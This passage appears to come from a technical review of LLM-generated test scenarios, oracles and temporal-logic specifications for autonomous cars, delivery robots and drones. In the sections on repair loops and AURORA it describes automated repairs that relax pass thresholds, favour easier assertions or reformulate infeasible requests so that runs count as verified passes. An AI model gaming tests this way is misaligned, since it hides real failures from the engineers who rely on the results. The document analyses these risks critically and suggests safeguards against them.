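Zolfaghari and colleagues wrote 59 reference scenarios: 24 with a stationary car, 15 with a moving car and 20 with a pedestrian. A generated scenario counts as correct if its wording is close enough to a reference, with deductions for wrong numbers or the wrong load. Each system gets an F1 score, which normally combines the share of generated scenarios that are correct with the share of required scenarios the system found. The Meta-Score is the average F1 over the three groups minus the standard deviation, so uneven results across the groups lower it.

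The table averages the results for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Llama 3.3. The mean F1 column is calculated from the published scores.

| System | What the model receives | Mean F1 | Meta-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegulaRAG | passages with their references | 90.9 | 82.99 |
| NoRAG | no text from the regulation | 80.5 | 57.94 |
| Hybrid | passages found by keyword and meaning | 78.7 | 56.71 |
| HippoRAG | passages found through a knowledge graph | 76.8 | 55.75 |
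| OpenAI-RAG | passages found with OpenAI's text vectors | 67.4 | 43.53 |
| R&R+RCS | RegulaRAG's passages without the references | 50.6 | 8.88 |

The team reports a 43% lead over the next-best system. On the plain average, the lead is about 13%.

Surprisingly, NoRAG came second, although it gave the model only the prompt and one example scenario. For moving cars and pedestrians, its scores were identical to RegulaRAG's with all three models. The models may have learned the regulation in training or inferred the pattern from the example. RegulaRAG's entire advantage over NoRAG comes from the 24 tests with a stationary car.

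The scoring rule, as printed, does not penalize surplus or invented scenarios. Under this rule, RegulaRAG's scores correspond to 15, 18 and 15 correct stationary-car scenarios with the three models, compared with 3, 14 and 8 for NoRAG. This is a real improvement, but GPT-4o with RegulaRAG still missed 9 of the 24. The team also tuned RegulaRAG's settings on the same scenarios and ran each combination only once.

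Simple retrieval performed worse than no retrieval. R&R+RCS scored zero in three of its nine combinations of model and scenario group. Zolfaghari and colleagues inspected the retrieved text and found that success depended mainly on having all the pieces of the table in the right order. Giving a model only part of the table apparently produces worse results than giving it none.

When the team added seven other vehicle regulations as distractors, HippoRAG was more accurate, with an F1 of 97% to 100%, while RegulaRAG's F1 fell as low as 82%. RegulaRAG used up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with almost 500,000 for HippoRAG. For a safety regulation that changes every few years, many companies would presumably pay for the extra tokens.

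### Does each value lead back to its clause?

Petrovic and Knoll say that RegulaRAG keeps every generated value attributable to the clause or table it came from. The fixed identifiers make this possible, but the finished scenarios don't include them. The model is prompted not to add notes or "index numbers or any other identifiers". The reference scenarios contain no clause numbers either. A reviewer can see which passages the model received, but not which one a particular number came from. Zolfaghari and colleagues leave measuring traceability to future work.

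The missing links would be useful here because the prompts override part of the regulation. The regulation specifies test speeds of 20, 42 and 60 km/h for a stationary car. The prompts instead call for every speed in the impact table, and the pedestrian prompt includes an instruction to disregard other speeds in the text. One reference scenario therefore tests a car at 10 km/h. This may be a sensible extra test, but a reviewer should be able to see that the speed comes from the table rather than the clause on test speeds.

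Links also help when a regulation changes. In March 2021, regulators adopted a proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), that added a car-to-bicycle test. RegulaRAG's reference scenarios use the 2020 text and include no bicycles. If every value had a clause number, software could list the tests that an amendment affects.

Petrovic and Knoll report that a later version of RegulaRAG declines to answer when the retrieved text doesn't support an answer. This is safer than a plausible guess when requirements have gaps.

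### Parcel software and door locks

Two industrial studies outside robot simulation had similar problems with details missing from the requirements. Arora, Herda and Homm (2024), in *Generating Test Scenarios from NL Requirements using Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, worked with Austrian Post on software for the devices that delivery staff carry. GPT-3.5 used the requirements, a user manual and one example to write 30 test scenarios, each a list of steps for a person to follow.

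Four experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5. Clarity averaged 4.77, but correctness averaged only 3.69, the lowest of five criteria. These averages exclude four scenarios that the experts rejected. If each of those counts as 1, correctness drops to about 3.3. The scenarios commonly missed or misstated steps that staff know about but the requirements don't mention, such as the app's switch from preparation to delivery mode. The experts blamed two of the rejections on the requirements or test descriptions, so the exercise also uncovered poor source text.

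In *Automatic Generation of vTESTstudio Test Cases from Natural Language Requirements*, a Chalmers thesis with Volvo Cars, Pan and Zhao (2026) used a language model to generate tests for vehicle control units. The model first turns a requirement into plain logical steps. A second stage matches each step to existing signals and functions in Volvo's test system, then builds the test table. Retrieval tended to improve the match with real signals. Fine-tuning on historical pairs of requirements and steps, from a set of 850, made the steps more consistent. To avoid near-copies across the training and test data, Pan and Zhao kept all tests from one requirement in the same split. Such near-copies may have inflated scores on NL2Scenic.

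They didn't run the generated tests or check that the test software would accept them, and they concluded that human review was still necessary. An anonymized example in the thesis shows what a reviewer would have to check. The requirement is that the rear door locks deactivate on request if a sensor is active and the vehicle's speed is zero. The corresponding test activates driving mode, sets the rear-left lock to active, requests deactivation and waits up to two seconds for the result.

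No step sets the speed to zero, unless the driving-mode function does so, and the two-second limit isn't in the requirement. Both may be fine, since engineers know things they don't write down. But this test came from the historical material, so a model trained on such pairs learns to add and omit details in the same way.

### What a trace link lets a reviewer check

A *trace link* records which requirement a part of a test came from. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software testing, recommends linking the requirement, the scenario, the executable actions and the pass criterion, so that a reviewer can tell which step introduced an error.

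The table does this for the car-to-car example by Lebioda and colleagues, combined with their published pass criteria.

| Regulation | Scenario | Pass criterion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 km/h when braking | 20 km/h | exactly 20, at target speed | tolerance and moment |
| Straight approach, at least 2 s | 11 m of road | none | no run-up; nothing checks the approach |
| Test starts at least 4 s before impact | 22 m of road | none | nothing checks the timing |
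| No impact at 20 km/h | stationary lead car | no collision until braking ends | unclear if the car never brakes |

Each file looks reasonable by itself, but the empty cells mark two scenario conditions that are not checked during the run. The oracle therefore would not detect an approach that was too short. The last row would also need a new criterion at 60 km/h, because the regulation permits an impact at up to 35 km/h there, which makes "no collision" too strict.

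GPT-4o wrote some trace links into its code without a separate tool. Comments in the sample function give a requirement number beside most of the calculations, which makes the function easy to follow. But one comment wrongly describes the lead car as facing backward, while the code turns it forward, as required. A program could check that each cited clause exists and contains the same number as the scenario, but a person still has to judge whether it's the right clause.

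### When one model writes both the scenario and its oracle

The delivery robot is required to stop at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian. A model might treat this as the distance between the robot's centre and the pedestrian's, and write both the scenario and the oracle that way. A robot 0.7 metres long that stops with its centre 0.5 metres from the pedestrian's has probably already hit them, but the run passes. Comparing the scenario with the oracle won't expose the mistake because both contain it.

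Separate prompts reduce this risk but don't remove it. In the Munich pipeline, GPT-4o received different requirements for the starting conditions and the pass criteria, so a mistake in one doesn't necessarily carry over to the other, but the model could still misread a shared term the same way in both. Liang, Gan and colleagues likewise note that agents in a team can make the same errors when they share models and context. They add that a checker with an independent source contributes new evidence even if it uses the same model. For a braking test, that source could be the original clause instead of the first model's summary.

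A correct oracle doesn't make up for a faulty scenario either. A car that never meets the pedestrian passes the "no collision" check, just like the delivery robot that drives past an empty pavement. The requirement for a braking demand of at least 5 m/s² offers some protection, because there is nothing to brake for when nobody is in front of the car, but only if the test program counts a missing braking event as a failure.

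Repair loops add another risk. When a test fails, the cause may be the robot software, the scenario or the oracle, and a model that can edit the scenario or the oracle can easily make the test pass even if the software is at fault. Liang, Gan and colleagues cite work on ordinary software in which repeated repair favoured assertions that were easier to pass. Letting the loop fix file errors but not change the pass criterion would remove the most direct way to hide a failure.

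Parts of the oracle don't need a language model. Ordinary software can look up the permitted impact speed in the regulation's table, given the speed and load. Someone can write the remaining criteria before seeing the scenario. A formal notation such as temporal logic would make these criteria more precise, but not necessarily correct. A simple way to check the oracle is to run the test with emergency braking switched off. The oracle should then report a failure. If it doesn't, the unfinished collision check is a good place to start looking.

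## Formal specifications drafted by language models

Temporal logic can describe the scenario as well as the oracle. Several driving projects now have a language model translate the description of an encounter into formal conditions, such as how close a car must be when it cuts in. A *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then finds motions for the other road users. A *monitor* checks the resulting run against the conditions and accepts or rejects it. The language model therefore doesn't have to do the arithmetic, which should help with tasks like the pedestrian test by Lebioda and colleagues.

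### Always, eventually and the robustness margin

*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about how measured quantities, such as distance and speed, change over time. Its basic conditions compare a quantity with a number, for example d ≥ 0.5, where d is the distance in metres between the delivery robot and the pedestrian. Two operators add time. "Always", written G, requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval. "Eventually", written F, requires it to hold at some moment. The robot's pass criterion for a 20-second run could be:

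G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5)

The *robustness margin* is a signed number for how far a run is from the boundary between satisfying a formula (positive) and violating it (negative). For the basic condition, it is d − 0.5 at each moment. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the usual rules for building up larger formulas:

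- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The margin is 0.075 m if the robot's closest approach is 0.575 m, and −0.2 m if it is 0.3 m.

Changing one letter of the formula, from G (always) to F (eventually), makes it useless as a safety check. F[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5) requires the robot to be at least half a metre from the pedestrian at only one moment in the interval. If the robot starts 12 m away and later hits the pedestrian, the formula is still satisfied with a margin of at least 11.5 m. A large margin is therefore evidence of safety only if the formula correctly expresses the requirement.

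Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) argue in *SPECOLA* that, with the right formula, margins are more informative than pass rates. Their tool tracks margins in nine simulation environments, including CARLA. In one example, a robot arm must close a drawer while contact forces stay below 140 newtons. Peaks of 60 and 139 newtons both pass, but their margins are 80 newtons and 1 newton. Margins in different units need scaling before a formula combines them, since otherwise a margin of 1 newton would count as worse than one of 2 metres. *AURORA* also uses margins, for drones and ground vehicles.

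### The delivery robot in numbers

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 m

With the required gap of 0.5 m, the robot needs 1.925 m. The table gives the outcome for a pedestrian who steps into its path at three distances and stands still.

| Distance ahead | Room beyond 1.925 m | Slowest reaction that still passes | Value as a test |
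|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | −0.925 m | none | impossible |
| 2.0 m | 0.075 m | 0.25 s | useful |
| 6.0 m | 4.075 m | 2.9 s | trivial |

At 1.0 m, a robot that began braking instantly would still hit the pedestrian, because it needs 1.125 m to stop. At 6.0 m, software that takes almost three seconds to notice a person still passes. At 2.0 m, the test distinguishes a robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds from one that needs 0.3.

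The useful test is also sensitive to timing. In a simulator that updates ten times a second, the robot moves 0.15 m per update. If the pedestrian appears one update late, the distance is 1.85 m and a robot that works perfectly fails the test. An engineer would therefore aim for a slightly longer distance, say between 2.1 and 2.5 m.

The scenario needs a formula too. A natural first attempt is

F[0,10] (in_path and 1.925 ≤ d ≤ 2.5)

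This looks right, but it lets the trivial test through. Suppose the pedestrian steps out at 6.0 m and stands there while a slow robot rolls on. When the robot is 2.4 m away, the pedestrian is in its path at an allowed distance, so the formula is satisfied. The correct version uses a third operator, "until" (U), which requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another does:

(not in_path) U[0,10] (in_path and 1.925 ≤ d ≤ 2.5)

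The distance d now has to be between 1.925 m and 2.5 m when the pedestrian enters the path. The margin for these limits is the smaller of d − 1.925 and 2.5 − d, which is 0.075 at 2.0 m, −0.925 at 1.0 m and −3.5 at 6.0 m. A monitor would reject both useless tests because their margins are negative.

The solver finds numbers that satisfy such a formula. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s takes one second to cover the 1.2 m to the path. The robot travels 1.5 m in that time, so the pedestrian must set off when the robot is 3.5 m away. This example involves a single equation, but a scenario with several vehicles on curved roads involves many that depend on one another.

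### Solving again while the test runs

In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the conditions for tests of self-driving cars. GPT-5 picks each vehicle's route on a map, writes the conditions in pseudocode, and translates them into Python for the solver Z3, leaving some of the numbers open. Z3 chooses the starting positions and divides each vehicle's motion into stretches with their own speed, acceleration and duration, so that the vehicles follow the ordinary equations of motion and meet every condition.

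The software under test drives the ego vehicle and may not do what the solver assumed. Rong and colleagues therefore run Z3 repeatedly during the simulation, starting each time from the vehicles' current state. In one scenario, a car ahead must turn into a driveway when it is 50 m in front of the ego vehicle. The car turned while the ego vehicle was still far away when Z3 ran only once, but waited for it to approach when Z3 ran repeatedly.

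Repeated solving had a 23% higher success rate across four scenarios. The team wrote the conditions for this comparison by hand to exclude language-model errors, so the figure measures only the benefit of repeated solving.

The team tested the full pipeline on 80 descriptions, 20 of them used for development. Each description involved one other vehicle, and all used the same map. The team wrote the success checks by hand, so a misreading by GPT-5 could count as a failure. These checks covered the routes, the interaction and its trigger. The pipeline succeeded more often than ProSim, a traffic model trained on recorded driving, even though ProSim received waypoints from the solver's plans. ProSim's most common mistake was missing the solver's precise timing.

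### Clauses that name whom they may move

A solver can satisfy every condition and still produce a useless test. For example, one condition might make another car cut in close to the ego vehicle, while a second requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance. The solver can easily satisfy the second by moving the other car away.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, prevent this by giving each clause an owner, the only road user whose motion it may change. They call the road user who creates the danger the *attacker*. These are three of the clauses for a lead car that brakes, slightly simplified:

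| Clause | Owner | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | lead car | brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for 1 s, so that an ego vehicle that doesn't react would hit it |
| Observation | lead car | brakes harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 s, which marks when the attack becomes visible |
| Response | ego vehicle | from 0.6 s after that moment, stays more than 0.5 m behind the lead car |

A language model drafts the clauses from a description, using a fixed list of measurable quantities. Ordinary software, called a type checker, then applies five rules:

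- The clauses use only known quantities, and their time intervals fit within the run.
- Each clause has an owner and lists every other road user that it refers to.
- The ego vehicle's clauses don't depend on the attacker until the attack is visible.
- There is an attack, and the original traffic doesn't already contain it.
- The speeds and accelerations are physically possible.

The model has up to three rounds to correct errors. This repair loop is like that of *ARISE* but takes place before any simulation, and the system never runs a draft that still fails. None of the rules compares the clauses with the description, so a specification can pass if it is consistent but describes the wrong encounter.

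The solver starts from five seconds of traffic, either recorded or produced by a model trained on recordings, and changes it as little as possible. It first moves the attacker while the ego vehicle keeps to its original path. Then it holds the attacker's motion fixed and looks for a response that lets the ego vehicle avoid the crash. If it finds one, a crash by the software under test is a meaningful failure. In the delivery-robot example, this step would rule out the pedestrian at 1.0 m. Finally, the monitor checks every clause exactly.

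### Results with specifications written by researchers

On 400 cases of cars cutting in or braking ahead, 71% of attempts produced a valid scenario. Zeng and colleagues judged validity with programs that share no code with the specification. These programs checked that the attack took place, that the ego vehicle avoided a collision, and that the attacker stayed on the road without hitting anyone else. The strongest alternative, a hand-written weighted sum of goals that the team tuned for each type of encounter, reached 57%, which is 14 percentage points lower (95% interval 9 to 18).

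Without ownership, clauses could move both vehicles, and the rate of valid scenarios fell to 1%. Solving for both vehicles at the same time lowered the rate only to 66%, but the attacker then hit the ego vehicle's original path in 41% of the cut-ins, although the specification called for an unsafe gap and no collision.

The monitor accepted 204 of the 400 outputs, and 203 of those were valid. It also rejected 81 valid outputs, which seems acceptable given that it let through only one invalid test.

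All of these results come from specifications in the team's own library, with constants that the researchers set during development. They are evidence about the solver and the monitor, but provide little evidence about drafts by language models. The library also did much worse on other encounters. Only 15% of attempts were valid for pedestrians crossing, the closest match to the delivery robot's test.

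The braking scenarios were often too easy because the solver makes the smallest change that satisfies the clauses. In one data set, the median valid scenario required the ego vehicle to brake at only 0.5 m/s², and just 1 of 73 required 2 m/s² or more. This is the same problem as the pedestrian at 6.0 m. The team then added a clause under which an ego vehicle that had not yet reacted would need to brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop behind the lead car. Of the 64 resulting valid scenarios, 33 required at least 2 m/s². A written requirement rarely specifies how difficult a scenario should be, so the person or model drafting the specification has to choose.

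### Results with drafted specifications

Language-model drafts were much less reliable. The US road-safety agency NHTSA sorts crashes into 37 types according to what happened just before them, and the available traffic data can represent 16 of these. Zeng and colleagues had DeepSeek V4-Pro draft specifications for all 16, but only 38 of the 304 attempts were valid. Eleven types had at least one valid scenario, though four of those had only one, and all 24 attempts failed for vehicles crossing straight over at junctions without signals.

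The team also compared drafted logic with drafted *loss code*, a program that computes a penalty for the solver to minimize. Six language models wrote both. In the comparison the team had planned in advance, logic had an advantage of 0.04, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.14, so it may have had no advantage. Over all attempts, 152 of 698 were valid with logic and 100 of 698 with code. This difference can't be attributed to the notation alone, because the logic pipeline solved for the attacker first, whereas the code pipeline solved for both vehicles together.

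The problem persisted with stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol produced valid scenarios in 14 of 42 attempts that used logic, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 9 of 34. The type checker helped somewhat. It rejected 111 of the 698 first drafts. Those 111 would have produced 3 valid scenarios if run unchecked, and they produced 15 after repair.

Results also varied greatly between repeated drafts. The team compared pairs of drafts written for the same description and the same five-second window of traffic. In 52 of the 75 pairs with at least one valid draft, the other draft was invalid. When a draft was valid, the other draft in its pair was also valid slightly less than half the time. A published success from a single draft is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline will handle that description again.

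Most of the failures came from drafts that were too strict. The solver couldn't satisfy a clause about staying on the road in 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached it. These drafts typically confined a crossing or turning vehicle to the ego vehicle's road.

A specification that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict. The monitor rejects the result of an overly strict specification, which exposes the problem, but when the specification is too loose, the solver finds an easy solution and the monitor accepts it, so the failure goes unnoticed. The monitor's record of 203 out of 204 doesn't cover this case, because those specifications were written by researchers who knew what they wanted.

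### What the solver and monitor guarantee

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which uses no language model. People write the scenario in OpenSCENARIO's newer language. A solver produces a coarse plan, a motion planner turns it into realistic driving, and a monitor built from the same specification rejects runs that don't comply.

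| System | Author of the specification | Search for motions | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Z3, repeated during the run | hand-written success checks |
| Zeng and colleagues | researchers or a language model | step-by-step improvement of existing traffic | monitor from the same specification |
| Bartocci and colleagues | people | solver for the plan, then a motion planner | monitor from the same specification |

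Any solution Z3 returns satisfies the conditions it received. This guarantee applies to a simplified model in which vehicles never deviate sideways from their paths, and it depends on assumptions about what the ego vehicle will do next. Rong and colleagues also loosen the tolerances step by step, up to a maximum, until Z3 finds a solution. Their success checks don't cover whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a crash.

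The step-by-step method by Zeng and colleagues isn't guaranteed to find a solution, so a failed search doesn't prove that the encounter is impossible. When it succeeds, the result includes an avoidable attack. But the attacker's motion is fixed in advance, so the attacker may miss if the software under test drives differently before the attack. Repeated solving suits that situation better.

RoadLogic's coarse plan satisfies the specification, but the motion planner may depart from that plan while making the driving realistic. The final run can be trusted because the monitor checks it against the specification.

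None of these guarantees ensures that the formal specification matches the original requirement. If the language model wrongly writes that the pedestrian steps out at 6.0 m, a perfect solver will produce exactly that and a perfect monitor will confirm it, but the test will be useless. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that language-model errors can propagate through their system.

Relaxing conditions when the solver finds no solution can also make a test drift from its requirement. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) keeps safety conditions strict but may relax parts of the task when no flight path satisfies everything. This makes sense for a drone that still needs a route, but a test generator could relax the condition that hides the pedestrian behind the van.

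### How often the translation is wrong

The most relevant error rates come from *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of engineering requirements with real quantities and units. In one example, the text gives 10,000 feet and 200 knots, and the formula has to express the altitude in metres and the speed in metres per second. Four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, matched the reference formula in 17% to 31% of the English cases.

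Exact matching also rejects equivalent formulas. But when people judged the formulas by meaning on 100 English cases, they accepted only 53% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 50% of DeepSeek-V4's. Newer models may do better, though the results with drafted driving scenarios give little reason to expect a large improvement.

A small model with 4 billion parameters, which Ye and colleagues trained to use tools for unit conversion and arithmetic, also scored 53%. It did much better than the large models on exact matching, probably in part because it learned the form the benchmark uses during training.

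Software requirements without numbers seem easier to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used linear temporal logic, an older logic that can express "always" and "eventually" but only about true-or-false statements. Six models translated each of 15 requirements five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT-5-mini to 83% for GPT-5.2.

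Only two of the errors counted were syntax errors. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened in 32 cases. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

One of these mistakes, which is easy to miss, involved a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. GPT-5-mini wrote, in effect, "always, if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". When either condition holds, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole formula true whether or not the override is permitted. The formula therefore does not prohibit the override under those conditions, as the requirement intended. Across the six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct.

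A delivery robot can satisfy the specification "Always, if a pedestrian is in the path, the robot stops within two seconds" on an empty pavement, because no pedestrian is ever in its path. The specification needs a separate "eventually" clause that requires a pedestrian to enter the path during the test.

Language models can also misinterpret small words. In an aerospace requirement discussed in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple "not" when it meant "until". Other requirements are ambiguous in themselves. Fushimi and colleagues give the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which allows a robot to drive through A to reach B only if "while avoiding A" applies to C alone. Their method keeps a formula for each reading, so that a user can compare the resulting paths and choose.

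Automatic sanity checks catch few errors of meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a specialized translator whose output had correct syntax 93.7% of the time but the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. The evaluation also tested whether each formula was satisfiable and nontrivial. Overall, 86.2% of outputs passed all three checks, so at least 58.4% passed them but had the wrong meaning.

### Withholding doubtful drafts

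A pipeline can withhold drafts that seem likely to be wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) computes a suspicion score for each formula from two signals. One is a check in which a language model translates the formula back into English and another judges whether the result matches the original instruction. The other is disagreement between repeated drafts. The system withholds any formula that scores above a threshold set using examples with known correct translations.

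Disagreement between drafts has to be measured by meaning. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent. Only 37% of its pairs of drafts matched in structure, but some of the formulas that differed were equivalent. Wang and colleagues therefore group drafts that mean the same thing before counting.

Neither disagreement nor back-translation was a strong indicator of errors in signal temporal logic formulas drafted by GPT-5.2. Given one wrong formula and one right one, disagreement ranked the wrong one as more suspicious about 66% of the time and back-translation about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both reached about 87% for a different logic, about spatial relations, with a model trained for the task.

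The method mathematically guarantees a limit on the share of all inputs that lead to an accepted wrong formula, averaged over many uses. This is easy to mistake for a limit on the share of accepted formulas that are wrong, which can be much higher. Suppose half of all drafts are wrong and the limit is 5%. Within that limit, a score that perfectly separated correct drafts from wrong ones would let the system accept 55% of drafts, about one in eleven of them wrong. A score unrelated to correctness would let it accept only 10%, half of them wrong. The guarantee assumes that new requirements resemble the examples used to set the threshold, so a company would need its own collection of checked translations.

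An engineer can also check a draft formula without reading temporal logic, by evaluating it on a few runs whose verdicts are already known, much as with the braking oracle. For example, a run in which the pedestrian steps out at 6.0 m and the robot stops late would expose the error in the first version of the scenario formula.

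## Measurements of whether the run did what was asked

A monitor can reject a single bad run, and it can also show how common silent failures are across a whole benchmark. *AURORA*, published in September 2026, measures this for scenarios that combine road vehicles with a drone. In its first structured configuration, every scenario ran to the end, but 34% to 58%, depending on the language model, violated conditions in their own specifications.

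### One request through AURORA

In one published request, a van approaches the ego vehicle from 45 metres behind. A drone tracks the van and has to warn the ego vehicle once the van is within 20 metres.

The language model fills in a specification for this rather than writing simulator code. The specification covers the surroundings, the vehicles, the drone's mission, the radio links, the events that trigger other events, and the success conditions. Every number has a label for its *provenance*, meaning where it came from. The 45 and 20 metres are *explicit* because the user stated them. The van's speed might be *inferred* from the request, and the drone's altitude might be a *default*. The same labels would expose the silent defaults in PlannerForge, by Gao and colleagues.

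Ordinary software converts the specification into a graph. Its nodes are the van, the ego vehicle, the drone, the radio link, the warning and the success conditions, and its edges record which nodes depend on which. The graph also connects each success condition to the check that evaluates it and to the numbers that can affect the result. If the warning never arrives, the software can trace the failure to a short list of possible causes, such as the drone's altitude or the trigger distance.

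Software also chooses the location. It scores candidate stretches of road on four equally weighted criteria: whether the road suits the traffic event, the airspace is clear, the drone could see the vehicles, and the radio would reach them. It then moves vehicles onto usable lanes and corrects drone routes that run into buildings. It uses intervals for timing, such as a maximum delay between sending and receiving a warning. The drone starts its mission only once it has reached its altitude, rather than after a fixed delay.

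Placement can cause a silent failure. Suppose the only free position for the van is 18 metres behind the ego vehicle. The 20-metre trigger condition is already met when the run starts, so the warning goes out immediately. The log shows a warning sent and received, but the van never closed in from 45 metres. AURORA adjusts triggers after placement to avoid such cases. If it lowered this one to 15 metres, the warning would come at a sensible moment, but not at the distance the user specified.

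The system checks a scenario at three stages. It first checks types, units and ranges, then whether the placements, routes and radio links can work on the chosen map. After the run, it evaluates the success conditions on the trace and gives each a robustness margin. This last check is necessary because some requirements depend on how everything moves. In one example, a drone had to track a bus, and the trace showed that a warning reached the ego vehicle before the drone had got close to the bus and begun tracking it properly.

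### Repair that protects the user's numbers

If a condition fails, AURORA edits only the parts of the scenario that the graph connects to the failure. It first changes one number at a time, then tries changing up to five together. If that doesn't work, the language model may revise up to six fields. A simplified motion model screens the numerical edits first, because full simulation takes most of the time. The median repair took 194 to 249 seconds, depending on the language model.

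The numerical search looks for the edit with the lowest cost:

cost = max(0, wanted margin − smallest margin) + λ × Σ (weight × |change| / allowed range)

The first term penalizes conditions that still fail or only just pass. The second penalizes changes to the scenario, giving more weight to changes in explicit values, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Some invented numbers for the van show what the weights do. In a 10-second run, the van gains 2.1 metres per second on the ego vehicle and gets no closer than 24 metres, so the drone never sends the warning. The margin is 20 − 24 = −4 metres, and the wanted margin is 1 metre. Two edits would achieve it:

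| Edit | Change / allowed range | Weight | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the trigger distance from 20 to 25 m | 5 / 100 = 0.05 | 10 (explicit) | 0.5 |
| Raise the van's gain from 2.1 to 2.6 m/s | 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 | 1 (inferred) | 0.1 |

Without the weights, the search would change the trigger distance, which the user stated. With them, it speeds up the van.

The weights penalize changes to the user's numbers but don't forbid them. *AURORA* reports that some repairs relaxed the thresholds for passing. Such an edit can turn a failure into a pass without bringing the run closer to the request. The repair log records these edits, so a reviewer can find them. A stricter system would leave the user's explicit values alone and report when it couldn't repair the scenario without changing them.

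### Results on AURORA-Bench

AURORA-Bench contains 200 requests in 12 categories, with 904 annotated requirements, or about 4.5 per request. The full experiment used 50 of the requests: 40 ordinary, five at the limit of feasibility, and five infeasible. Five language models attempted all 50 in six configurations.

In the first three configurations, the model wrote simulator code directly. It had only the request in the first, the request and documentation in the second, and retrieved facts about the simulator as well in the third. The fourth configuration introduced the specification, the graph and a fixed program that runs the scenario. The fifth added the feasibility check, and the sixth added repair and trace checks during the process.

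The *completion rate* is the share of requests whose scenario ran to the end without an error. A completed run is a *verified pass* if all the conditions in its specification held, and a *silent failure* otherwise. *Prompt fidelity* measures how well the specification matches the annotated requirements.

| Model | Completed, direct code from request alone | Silent failures, first structured version | Verified passes before repair | Verified passes after repair | Silent failures after repair |
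|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 42% | 56% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 58% | 48% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 34% | 70% | 84% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 38% | 54% | 74% | 26% |

Documentation raised the completion rate of direct code to between 68% and 94%. Retrieved facts helped two models and hurt two others. The specification and fixed program raised the rate to 100% for every model, but 111 of those 250 runs were silent failures.

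The feasibility check raised verified passes only from 56% to 58% on average. Repair raised them to 74% but left 64 silent failures. It worked well for spatial arrangements, sequences and patrols, and less well for conditional requests, in which one event has to lead to another. The experiment used a single simulation seed, and GPT-5.4-mini's gain of 10 percentage points represents only five scenarios. Still, all five models improved, so the benefit is probably real.

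How often direct code fails silently is unknown, because the trace checks came from the specifications and direct code has none. The AURORA team could have written checks from the annotated requirements and applied them to all six configurations, which would have shown whether the structured format causes silent failures, prevents them or only makes them visible.

### What a verified pass can miss

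The language model writes the success conditions when it interprets the request. If it drops the warning from the van scenario, no condition requires a warning, and a run without one passes. Prompt fidelity can reveal the omission in the benchmark, where requests are annotated, but an engineer with a new request has no annotations to compare against. Every model's prompt fidelity was at least 97%, though with about 225 requirements across the fifty requests, even 98% would mean roughly four or five were lost.

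This also makes the models hard to rank. GPT-5.5 had perfect fidelity but the most silent failures. Its scenarios may have been worse, or it may have written more or stricter conditions for them to meet than the other models did, which would make failures more likely.

The five infeasible requests, which the system should ideally reject, are a more serious concern. With the full system, three models completed all 50 requests and the other two had one rejection each, so every model completed at least four infeasible requests. *AURORA* explains that the parsing step may reformulate an infeasible request. If the new version passes, it counts as a verified pass even though nobody requested that test. Up to four of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 42 verified passes could come from requests reformulated in this way.

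Fidelity scores were the same with and without repair, which the AURORA team takes as a sign that repair didn't broadly damage the requests. This is weak evidence unless the team scored the specifications after repair, because repair couldn't have affected a score calculated before it.

Repairing a scenario automatically is riskier when the drone runs real tracking software. In AURORA, the drone follows one of three built-in missions, so if it loses the van, the scenario is at fault. When the tracking software itself is being tested, losing the van is a test result, and a repair loop that slowed the van would hide it. The specification therefore needs to mark which conditions concern the scenario, and the loop should make repairs only when those conditions fail.

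The same team built the system and the benchmark, so the benchmark's requests may suit AURORA's three kinds of mission better than an outsider's would. The measured rates are good evidence that silent failures are common in this system, but they don't show how common such failures are in other systems.

### A frozen traffic signal

In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test simulated cars that receive radio messages from traffic lights and other vehicles. They trace one ineffective test from the request to its cause. Wu and Zhang also led the work on AURORA.

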